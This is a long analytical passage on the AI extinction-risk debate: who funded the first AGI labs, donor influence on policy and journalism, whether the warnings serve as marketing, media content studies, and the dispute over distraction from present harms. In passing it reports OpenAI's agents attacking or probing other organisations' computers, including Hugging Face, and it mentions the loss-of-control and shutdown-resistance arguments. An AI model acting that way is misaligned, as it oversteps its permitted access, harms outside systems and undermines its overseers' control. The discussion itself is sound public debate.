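Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference, in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, when respectable investors had no interest in AGI. Hassabis asked Thiel for money at Thiel's mansion afterward, and Thiel put $1.85 million into the company that became DeepMind. Tallinn, convinced of the danger by Yudkowsky's writing, invested the next year. Legg wrote on LessWrong in 2011 that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

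Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, feared that one company would control AGI. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. That May he emailed Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway and that someone other than Google should do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December and announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI received far less. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, headed by Holden Karnofsky, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined the board. Helen Toner, who had worked for him, became a director in 2021 and voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

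Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they doubted OpenAI's caution. Tallinn led their first funding round of $124 million and put in $25 million himself. Moskovitz also invested. The following year Bankman-Fried's companies bought a stake for $500 million, which the bankruptcy estate later sold for about $1.3 billion to help repay FTX's customers. The founders of each new laboratory thought the previous one couldn't be trusted with AGI, but by starting a competitor they gave the others more reason to hurry.

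In 2023, Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

Yudkowsky did not want OpenAI built and has called its founding a disaster for humanity's chances. The people who fund AI laboratories and the people who want to close them have common intellectual origins, but by 2015 they had begun to disagree about what to do. The investors were motivated by more than greed. Tallinn has said that he invested in DeepMind to have some influence over it, and he has admitted that helping to start Anthropic was also a kind of proliferation. If AGI was coming anyway, the investors preferred that it be built by developers who worried about it. That preference is justified only if these developers behaved better than the ones who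 would otherwise have led, which is not obvious after the events of 2026.

Torres also suggests that without the doomers there would probably be no race at all, which goes too far. Hinton and his students showed in 2012 what deep learning could do, using chips that Nvidia designed for video games. In 2017 researchers at Google, working on translation, invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese technology companies had ordinary commercial reasons to develop both. The frightened investors' money mattered most at the beginning, when a couple of million dollars could keep a company like DeepMind alive, and hardly mattered by the time Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. These investors may well have brought the race forward by some years and decided who would compete in it.

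Torres concludes that governments should stop listening to these people because they helped create the danger and now ask to be put in charge of it. This is a good argument against putting them in charge, but they may still be right that the danger is real.

### Money for politics and opinion

Donors who fear AGI have also tried to shape what officials, students and reporters think about it. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had helped to start, was paying the salaries of AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon said it chose them for their expertise and did not tell them what to advise. Congressional offices have taken fellows paid for by outside groups for decades, because members can't afford enough scientists of their own. But a senator with only one AI adviser will probably think about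 the same risks as that adviser, even if nobody gives any instructions.

The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy also funded student clubs at Stanford and other universities that recruited promising computer scientists to work on AI risk. Coefficient still invites applications from campus groups, training programmes and media projects. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers and is partly funded by Coefficient, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, most of them small, and offers up to $200,000 to someone changing career.

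The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to work in established newsrooms. Its donors include Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, and it says they have no control over what the reporters write. The Future of Life Institute also pays online video makers directly. According to Manifund, the institute said in September 2026 that it would favour material about the race to replace people, growing harms and loss of control. Funding videos on this basis is advocacy, and viewers should be told who paid for them.

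Outright political spending came later, and the doomers' opponents spent first. In August 2025, Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants a single set of light national rules instead of stricter state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety law. Meta also set up its own committees.

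Two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, responded that November with Public First, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. They hoped to raise $50 million, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave them $20 million. Donors who worry about AI dominate research grants but started well behind in election funding. Anthropic and OpenAI's Brockman, who gave as an individual, funded opposite sides, though the leaders of both companies have said AI might destroy humanity.

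### Are the warnings marketing?

In April 2023, Weiss-Blatt accused Altman of using fear of AI as a sales technique. She borrowed the line "The paranoia is the marketing" and an argument that the reporter Joseph Bernstein had made about Facebook. He had argued that people who said in 2018 that Facebook's adverts could swing any election were also telling advertisers how well the adverts worked. Similarly, she argued, a company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is telling investors and recruits that nothing matters more.

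Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies benefit politically from warnings of catastrophe. He wrote it for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies the effects of automated decisions. In December 1953 the heads of American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to say that the evidence of harm was not yet good enough and more research was needed. Other industries copied this defence, and even the nuclear industry, he points out, always played down its dangers. He argues that AI companies found a better defence in talking about enormous harms that might happen later. In his view, this talk makes the discrimination and deepfakes happening now seem small, and suggests that only the people who built such a dangerous thing can be trusted to control it.

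Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a change in what officials said. An American government document of 2016 and a European one of 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the statement on extinction, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in America. He adds that she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. He thinks it more likely that the executives noticed the story worked than that they planned this together.

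In an October 2026 article for Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball offers an explanation that doesn't require the executives to be lying. He argues that Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating the idea of brilliant men who create things the rest of us can't understand, in a culture already full of stories about intelligent machines. Politicians and reporters had little practice in questioning such men. The men now seem to believe the myth themselves, and they think their own genius is what makes AI dangerous. Combined with the belief that technical progress is unstoppable, this leaves the public free to be amazed or terrified, but not to ask whether anyone should build the technology.

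Ball is persuasive about why people defer to the industry, but he has the order of events partly backwards. Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had worked out the story of AI catastrophe before any of these companies had a product, and several of the companies exist because their founders had heard it. Kayser-Bril's sequence has gaps too. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction, but a non-profit wrote and published it. The clearest weakening of the AI Act came in the Commission's proposals of November 2025, two years after von der Leyen's speech, when European companies were complaining about costs and the US government was pressing the EU.

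During the uproar of September 2026, the newsletter Big Technology concluded that the warnings from Anthropic's researchers would be a "massive failure" as marketing. Politicians were using them to demand hearings and a pause in building data centres, just when both Anthropic and OpenAI needed fast growth to justify selling shares to the public. The newsletter did see a benefit for the whistleblowers, who could expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. But according to NDTV, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, which would mean that leaving cost him money.

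OpenAI suffered real setbacks, but the alarm over AI did not necessarily cause them. The company interrupted training and gave up a planned release after its own agents had attacked or probed other organisations' computers, and it might have done the same if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. The panic did not visibly frighten investors either. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 29 September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. It might not get that valuation, and its sales had grown quickly since March. Still, if OpenAI can hope to raise its valuation by more than half in six months, the alarm has probably not yet done it much financial harm.

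### What the companies lobbied for

The charge of regulatory capture, that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, is more precise than the charge of marketing, so it is easier to check. Suppose a law requires tests that cost $5 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the tests, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 10%. The big company might welcome the law, and frightening stories about AI would help to pass it. Altman seemed to fit the theory in May 2023, when he asked a Senate committee for a new agency to license the most powerful models.

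OpenAI's private conduct doesn't fit it very well. In June 2023 TIME reported that the company had lobbied European officials the previous year to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category, which would have brought stricter duties. Some of its arguments appeared in the final text. In 2024 it opposed the California safety bill. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of a model would be disastrous, although the kind of licence he had requested two years earlier might well have required such approval.

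OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, when its chief scientist thought the fear of extinction was absurd, which shows that a company can lobby heavily without believing in doom or pretending to. American disclosure forms give the amount and the subject but usually not which side the lobbyist took, so the sums alone don't show whether regulatory capture has occurred.

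There is little evidence that OpenAI used fear to obtain burdensome rules. The record better fits Kayser-Bril's version, in which companies talk about the distant future while resisting binding rules in the present. But Meta, then LeCun's employer, resisted such rules just as firmly while mocking fears of catastrophe, which suggests that OpenAI would have lobbied much the same way even if Altman had never mentioned the end of the world.

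Anthropic's motives are harder to judge because it has supported some binding rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The California law it had endorsed that September put its main duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and largely spared start-ups, so the $5 million example doesn't apply. Anthropic could still gain in less obvious ways. A company that already tests its models carefully loses little when the law makes its rivals do the same, and rules against giving away powerful models would hurt competitors that do so. But a company that sincerely thought untested models were dangerous would support the same laws, so Anthropic's support doesn't show whether it is motivated by safety or commercial advantage.

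### Sincere and useful

A fear of AGI can be both sincere and profitable, though most versions of the charge that such warnings are advertising assume it must be one or the other. Legg and Altman recorded their fears before they had anything to sell, and Altman's email to Musk was private, so it is hard to read these statements as advertising. Yet the belief was useful to them from the start. It gave them a reason to found a company and attracted talented people who would not have moved to work on a better search engine. It also let them tell themselves that building a dangerous machine was responsible.

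A person can sincerely hold a belief and still be biased about what follows from it. Believing that AI might kill everyone does not settle whether to stop building it, campaign for a treaty or raise another $10 billion. Executives who hold the belief have consistently concluded that they must keep building, and outsiders can fairly point out that this conclusion is convenient for them. That step in their reasoning deserves more suspicion than the fear itself, especially since people who gave up money, such as Coxon, or who had already left the industry, such as Hinton, share the fear.

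The campaigners have interests too. An organisation that exists to prevent a catastrophe would have to close if its staff decided the catastrophe wasn't coming. The Future of Life Institute paid its executive director about $475,000 in 2024, and Coefficient encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries to compete for talent. Shares in an AI company are a stronger incentive, but anyone who gives less weight to LeCun's optimism because Meta paid him should treat the campaigners' warnings similarly.

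Coefficient Giving says it is preparing for an influx of new donors, many of whom will probably have made their money from Anthropic. The company's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Groups that depend on such donors will have more money when Anthropic does well, and may find it awkward to demand that the company stop. Some funders have tried to avoid conflicts of interest. Astralis takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that when it invests in companies working on AI or biosecurity, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it pays people to argue for. This rule does not cover its donors' wealth.

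## How have news media covered the fear?

Donors can fund warnings about AI, and some pay reporters' salaries, but editors decide what to publish. For most of the past forty years, news media published little about people losing control of AI. The subject became more common in the New York Times in the years before 2016, and popular news sites published far more about AI's dangers after ChatGPT appeared. Even then, many more articles dealt with jobs, deception, privacy and bias than with extinction. These findings come from content analyses, in which people or software sort large collections of articles by subject and tone and count the articles in each group.

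### Thirty years of the New York Times

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016. They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how optimistic the paragraph was about AI and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

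One of the concerns was loss of control, and by 2016 the share of AI articles that raised it was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s. The researchers don't say when the rise began, but the example they quote is a 2009 report on computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had co-chaired the scientists' meeting at Asilomar, eight years before the conference that adopted the 23 principles. He and Fast also trained a program to recognise the concern and ran it on Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, where they found a similar trend.

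The tripling is less dramatic than it sounds, because the workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, in fewer than 3% of the paragraphs. A mention counted if just one of the three workers ticked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong, though requiring two votes would have missed about 40% of the genuine cases. Fast and Horvitz's definition of losing control also cites Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, so a film review could count as much as a scientist's warning.

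Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The amount of coverage changed much more than this balance. Fast writes in HackerNoon's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* that the share of the newspaper's articles discussing AI was more than four times as high in 2016 as in 2009. Readers therefore came across many more articles of both kinds.

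### A fear without an accident

The alarm about AI did not follow an accident comparable to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, although people usually start to fear a technology after it has hurt someone. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, tried to explain this with the social amplification of risk, a theory from 1988. In this theory, news of a danger passes through scientists, reporters, officials and ordinary people, each of whom can make it seem larger or smaller. The public's reaction then has further effects, such as new rules, higher insurance costs or a loss of trust, which can be greater than the original harm.

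Neri and Cozman collected Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 to find when people began to connect AI with risk. They found that existential risk was the main risk people connected with AI, and that the connection became popular after the last quarter of 2014. In that quarter, Musk spoke of summoning the demon and Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Neri and Cozman conclude that experts' public statements, rather than any disaster, drove the public's sense of the risk. They count new research institutes and a White House initiative on AI among the later effects.

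Neither Musk nor Hawking was an AI researcher, so the word "expert" applies to them only loosely. The timing also doesn't prove that their statements caused the change, since Bostrom's book had come out that July and AI was improving. But the explanation fits later events, as press interest fell when Hawking died and Musk turned to other things, and revived when Hinton left Google.

### Before and after ChatGPT

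Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release, ending on 31 May 2023. The articles contained 49,120 sentences about AI.

The researchers sorted these sentences by their frames. In this method, a frame is an outline of a familiar situation, with roles for the people and things in it. The frame for "warning", for example, has one role for whoever gives the warning and another for what they warn about. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the artists fill the first role and using the images fills the second. A program trained on FrameNet, a database of such situations, found about 420,000 frames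 in the sentences. The researchers then chose the common frames related to danger, including deception, weapons and crime, and compared how often they appeared before and after the release.

The Warning frame's share of all frames tripled. The combined share of danger frames grew much less, from 1.76% to 2.19%, and the share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Most of the increase in alarming articles came from the growth of AI coverage in general. The researchers' summary gives a tenfold rise in media attention, but their own figures show a rise from 132 articles a month to 842, or a little over sixfold. Given the shares above, about 50 articles a month used some language of danger before ChatGPT, and about 377 did after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, the later figure would still have been about 317. The researchers found the articles through Google,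 which may favour recent pages, so coverage may have grown less than these figures show.

A danger frame also doesn't show what the danger was or who faced it. One sentence in the collection, for example, was about the threat ChatGPT posed to Google's search business. To learn what the dangers were, two people read 200 danger sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. The main reason for the rise was specific misuse, such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams.

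The other reason was that journalists increasingly wrote about "AI risks" without explaining them. FrameNet has one frame for a thing at risk, as in "children are at risk", and another for a risky situation, where the writer need not say who or what might be harmed. The first grew to 1.39 times its earlier share and the second to 1.87 times. The two readers also found that broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled as a share of the danger sentences, from 13% to 28% by one count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other. Someone worried about deepfakes and someone worried about extinction could each think the same headline was about their own fear.

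Sanguinetti and Palomo built an "AI anxiety index" and found more negative headlines after ChatGPT's release than before it, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025). An analysis of British headlines from early 2023, cited in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, found many of them sensational and inclined towards warnings.

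### Extinction among the other harms

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted the negative effects of AI reported in the news into categories, which comes closer than counting warnings to showing how many concern extinction. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise every negative effect of AI in each article, and it found at least one in 16,312 of them. Two researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand to develop the categories, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

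| Kind of risk | Share of articles reporting harms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | job losses, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | harm to mental health, over-reliance on AI |
| Content safety | 8.3% | sexual images made without consent |
| Existential | 7.2% | human extinction, loss of control |
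| Environmental | 1.9% | carbon emissions, water use |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms. Economic risks alone, part of the first category, appeared in about a quarter of the articles, three and a half times as often as existential risks. Under 3% of all the AI articles the researchers collected mentioned existential risk.

The ranking is rough. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human readers, and the researchers dropped six other categories because it handled them too badly, so existential risk came fifth of only six harms. They also failed to retrieve about three-quarters of the articles they wanted, many of which were behind paywalls. Most importantly, the figures are averages over almost three years, so extinction may have taken up much more of the news in May and June 2023 and much less in quiet months.

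Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (in 9.1% of their articles about harms, compared with 6.8%) and environmental risks less often (0.7%, compared with 2.4%). These articles were published before David Sacks joined the White House and continued his attacks on "doomers" there. A second study by the same three researchers, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), compared six countries and found that American outlets on the left and right also used politicised language when they reported the risks.

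### How a warning becomes news

AGI doesn't exist yet, so reporters covering warnings about it have little to photograph and no scene where they can interview people. The easiest alternative is to build the story around a famous person. Press coverage of AI already depended on a small group of people. In their survey of earlier research, Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of thirty years of British and American news in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Women made up 6% of the experts. Another study found that the reporter Cade Metz had written more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in a sample from four outlets. Metz also reported Hinton's departure from Google. With so few people involved, one scientist's change of mind can alter the coverage considerably. After ChatGPT's release, the news sites also quoted people more and mentioned executives and political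 leaders more often.

Numerical estimates also attract coverage. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone makes a fresher headline than an expert's fear of AI, and the reporter doesn't have to judge whether the figure is right. In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors wrote in the New York Times that half of more than 700 leading AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. In a memorable comparison, they asked whether readers would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. The figure came from the 2022 AI Impacts survey. Few readers could have known that only about 160 of the respondents had answered that question, or that it was the version about losing control of AI, which drew higher estimates.

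Reporters can use images from films to illustrate a catastrophe that nobody has seen, and readers who know *The Terminator* need little explanation. Nick Diakopoulos, one of the three researchers who ranked the harms, complained in 2023 of "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI", according to Freethink. These images can also mislead, because a robot with a gun suggests hatred and a battlefield, but the argument about misplaced goals doesn't require either.

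Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, found traces of these images in a much larger collection of 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. Their software grouped words that writers use in similar contexts. One group of newspaper words included "dystopian" and "science fiction". Another included "doomsday", "autonomous weapons" and a phrase from the name of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign is about weapons that armies choose to build, but newspapers used its vocabulary in similar contexts to words about the end of the world. On Twitter, one group included "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out". The researchers published only a selection of these groups and were not trying to rank AI's dangers, so the results are better evidence of how people wrote about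 the fear than of how often they did.

They also interviewed AI professionals 57 times, in 2021 and 2023, about how they made sense of the technology. One software engineer said that he switched off completely when he heard words like "catastrophic". Anthis and colleagues suggest that a complicated warning loses its details as it spreads. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can become "superintelligence is coming", which investors may hear as good news. They did not measure how often this happens, but it would help explain why years of warnings coincided with so much investment.

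Open letters are easy for reporters to cover. They have a date, famous signatories and a sentence short enough to quote, and an editor can print the story the same day without waiting for something to go wrong. The one-sentence statement on extinction was especially easy to cover. According to Techdirt, it first appeared in the New York Times, under the headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". Once a letter is news, supporters and critics can write opinion pieces about it, and other papers can report on the argument.

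This repetition can make a claim seem more plausible. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the process an availability cascade in 1999. People judge a danger partly by how easily it comes to mind, so each report makes the next one more believable and more worth printing. True warnings can spread this way as well as false ones, so a cascade doesn't show whether the danger is real.

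### Panic or neglect?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, writing in Techdirt about the "AI panic" of 2023, says that the first articles about ChatGPT dealt with ordinary matters such as copyright and cheating students. In her account, the turning point came in February, when the Bing chatbot professed love for a New York Times reporter. Microsoft's chief technology officer said that software companies normally just fix a bug and apologise to the customer, but this bug had become one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. Weiss-Blatt argues that the press then competed to publish the most outlandish claim, and that this competition peaked with TIME's cover of 12 June, "The End of Humanity". Opinion pieces multiplied too. One writer warned that people might "starve, boil or freeze" as rival AIs used up the Earth's resources, and another called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking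 machines in the *Dune* novels.

Weiss-Blatt's critics make the opposite complaint, that journalists spent years treating a serious argument as science fiction. Hawking had worried about this in 2014, and Yudkowsky's prediction still drew laughter at the White House in 2023. A reader commented on Weiss-Blatt's article that the site had repeatedly mocked doomers without ever explaining their case and what was wrong with it.

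The New York Times rarely mentioned losing control of AI before about 2009, which supports the complaint that news media neglected the fear. Fast and Horvitz found that the link between AI and science fiction in the paper was strongest in the early 1990s. By 2010 to 2015, "doomsday" was among the keywords most closely tied to its AI articles, but the keyword alone doesn't show whether journalists had begun to take the subject seriously or were joking about it.

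Weiss-Blatt's claim has some support for the first half of 2023, when warnings and vague talk of risk both increased. But Ryazanov and colleagues traced most of the change to fraud and other misuse, and a commenter on her article remembered the year's panic as being mostly about jobs. Their study also covered only part of the press, and its collection ended one day after the statement on extinction appeared, so it missed nearly all the coverage of the statement and the TIME cover. For 2022 to 2024, the 7% share for existential risk doesn't suggest that the press was obsessed with extinction.

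Article counts understate the reach of a few big stories. Millions of people may see one magazine cover or one published conversation with Bing's chatbot, while a hundred reports on hospital software go almost unread. But the big stories may alarm readers less than their critics assume, because DIZH, a research programme of Zurich's universities, reports experiments in which people remained more concerned about AI's immediate risks after seeing dramatic warnings.

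"Panic" also means more fear than the danger deserves. The counts show how much journalists wrote about extinction, but whether that was too much depends on how great the danger is. The press was late and still too calm in 2023 if Hinton is right about the danger, but even 7% was too much if LeCun is right.

Some media researchers think the press has erred mostly by admiring AI too much. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, director of the Reuters Institute, cites a review of 30 studies in the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (2024). The review found mostly positive coverage with an emphasis on the economy. Nielsen acknowledges sensational stories about killer robots, but thinks journalists more often rely on the industry and accept its claims about what AI can do. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a more critical press, based on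 coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. But it also found that the three newspapers often treated AI's advance as inevitable, even when they were unsure where it would lead.

The same article can spread both hype and fear. A reporter who accepts a company's claim that its next model will transform the world has already accepted much of the doomers' argument, and only has to ask what happens if the transformation goes badly. Weiss-Blatt similarly argues that exaggerated hopes have helped exaggerate the fears.

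None of these counts includes articles from 2025 or 2026, so they can't show whether extinction was still a minority subject when Coxon's resignation went viral. They also can't show how coverage changed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and gave reporters a real incident to write about.

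## Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

A minority of news coverage of AI between 2022 and 2024 discussed extinction. Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and working conditions say warnings of extinction still drew attention away from harms already happening. This claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, goes back at least to a complaint Kate Crawford made in 2016. It became the main point of dispute between researchers on "AI ethics", who mostly study present harms, and researchers on "AI safety", who mostly study misuse and loss of control.

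People who say that talk of extinction crowds out present harms can mean different things. They may mean that someone who reads about extinction worries less about harms such as biased software, that newspapers and governments give such harms less attention, or that donors and clever graduates choose to fund or work on preventing extinction instead. A warning about extinction could dominate a government summit without changing what any voter worries about, so each claim needs its own evidence.

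### A letter that cited its opponents

The pause letter of March 2023 cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell of the Munk debate). The four had argued that language models imitate text without understanding it and that larger models do more social and environmental harm, and they became some of the letter's fiercest critics. Gebru left Google in a bitter dispute over the paper and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

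DAIR (2023) published the four researchers' reply on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had recommended themselves. But they thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from these and ignored exploited workers, mass data theft and the growing power of a few companies. They also objected that such talk shifts blame away from the people who build AI. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, and they wanted a say for the people affected, such as gig workers, artists, and moderators traumatised by filtering a model's outputs. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

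The four exaggerated when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it mentioned propaganda and lost jobs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a narrower criticism in the AI Snake Oil post *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation and the effect on workers were real risks, but thought the letter had picked the wrong versions of them. For example, they worried less about floods of machine-made propaganda than about people trusting inaccurate chatbots.

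Similar complaints followed each new warning. After Geoffrey Hinton left Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, asked people to recognise science fiction presented as science. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) appeared the day after the one-sentence statement. It argued that if the executives who signed really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Bender wrote that the real threat was wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that helps employers underpay their workers.

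### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and Émile Torres made a broader attack in a 2024 paper on where the goal of building AGI came from. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings through technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their argument that the ideals behind AGI descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people survive in the movement to build it. They argue that this produces systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability.

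Gebru and Torres think fear of AGI and the race to build it come from the same ideas. Some historical evidence supports this. Several early doomers met on the Extropians mailing list, and some of them helped the first AGI companies find funding. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. But where a belief came from doesn't show whether it is true, and Bostrom's argument about shutdown doesn't depend on any view of eugenics.

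In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label tells us anything, since it covers both people who want to ban superintelligence and people who are eager for it. Torres answers that effective altruists and accelerationists largely share a vision of the distant future. That may be true of some of them, but governments have to decide what companies may build now, and the two groups oppose each other on that question.

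Gebru and Torres, like Yudkowsky, want companies to stop trying to build AGI. According to Jaiswal (2025), their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* recommends well-defined systems with a limited scope. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays by giving it X-rays, but nobody can list the conditions for testing a machine that is supposed to do everything.

### Nature's editorial and Price's reply

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. It compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. It claimed that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries and investors to race to build it, and weakens the case for regulating AI companies. It also complained that a small group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion.

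Huw Price, a founder of the Cambridge centre for existential risk, replied with a colleague that July. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) then turned the reply into a general rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they treat many harmless chest pains as possible heart attacks.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather might cause rubber seals to fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management claimed to aim for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about one in ten million, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might kill eight billion people.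 Yann LeCun's p(doom) of under 0.01% could still be a thousand times that limit.

Price was right that Nature could not know enough to dismiss the danger, especially when scientists such as Stuart Russell took it seriously. He also answers the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a bad enough disaster, by saying that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

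But the rule doesn't address Nature's claim that talk of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build one. If that's true, a person who follows Price's rule has more reason than anyone to talk about the machine differently. Price himself wants the same researchers and regulators to work on both present harms and the risk of extinction, because decisions people make about AI now will limit their choices later.

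### Do readers forget the harms in front of them?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the claim about individual readers in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them after seeing the results.

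One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

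Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed several things, so they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The last experiment used all three questions.

The warnings raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the distraction hypothesis held for readers, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

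| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | yes |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | no |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | no |
| How likely are they? | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | no |
| How likely are they? | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | no |
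| How significant would they be? | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | narrowly no |
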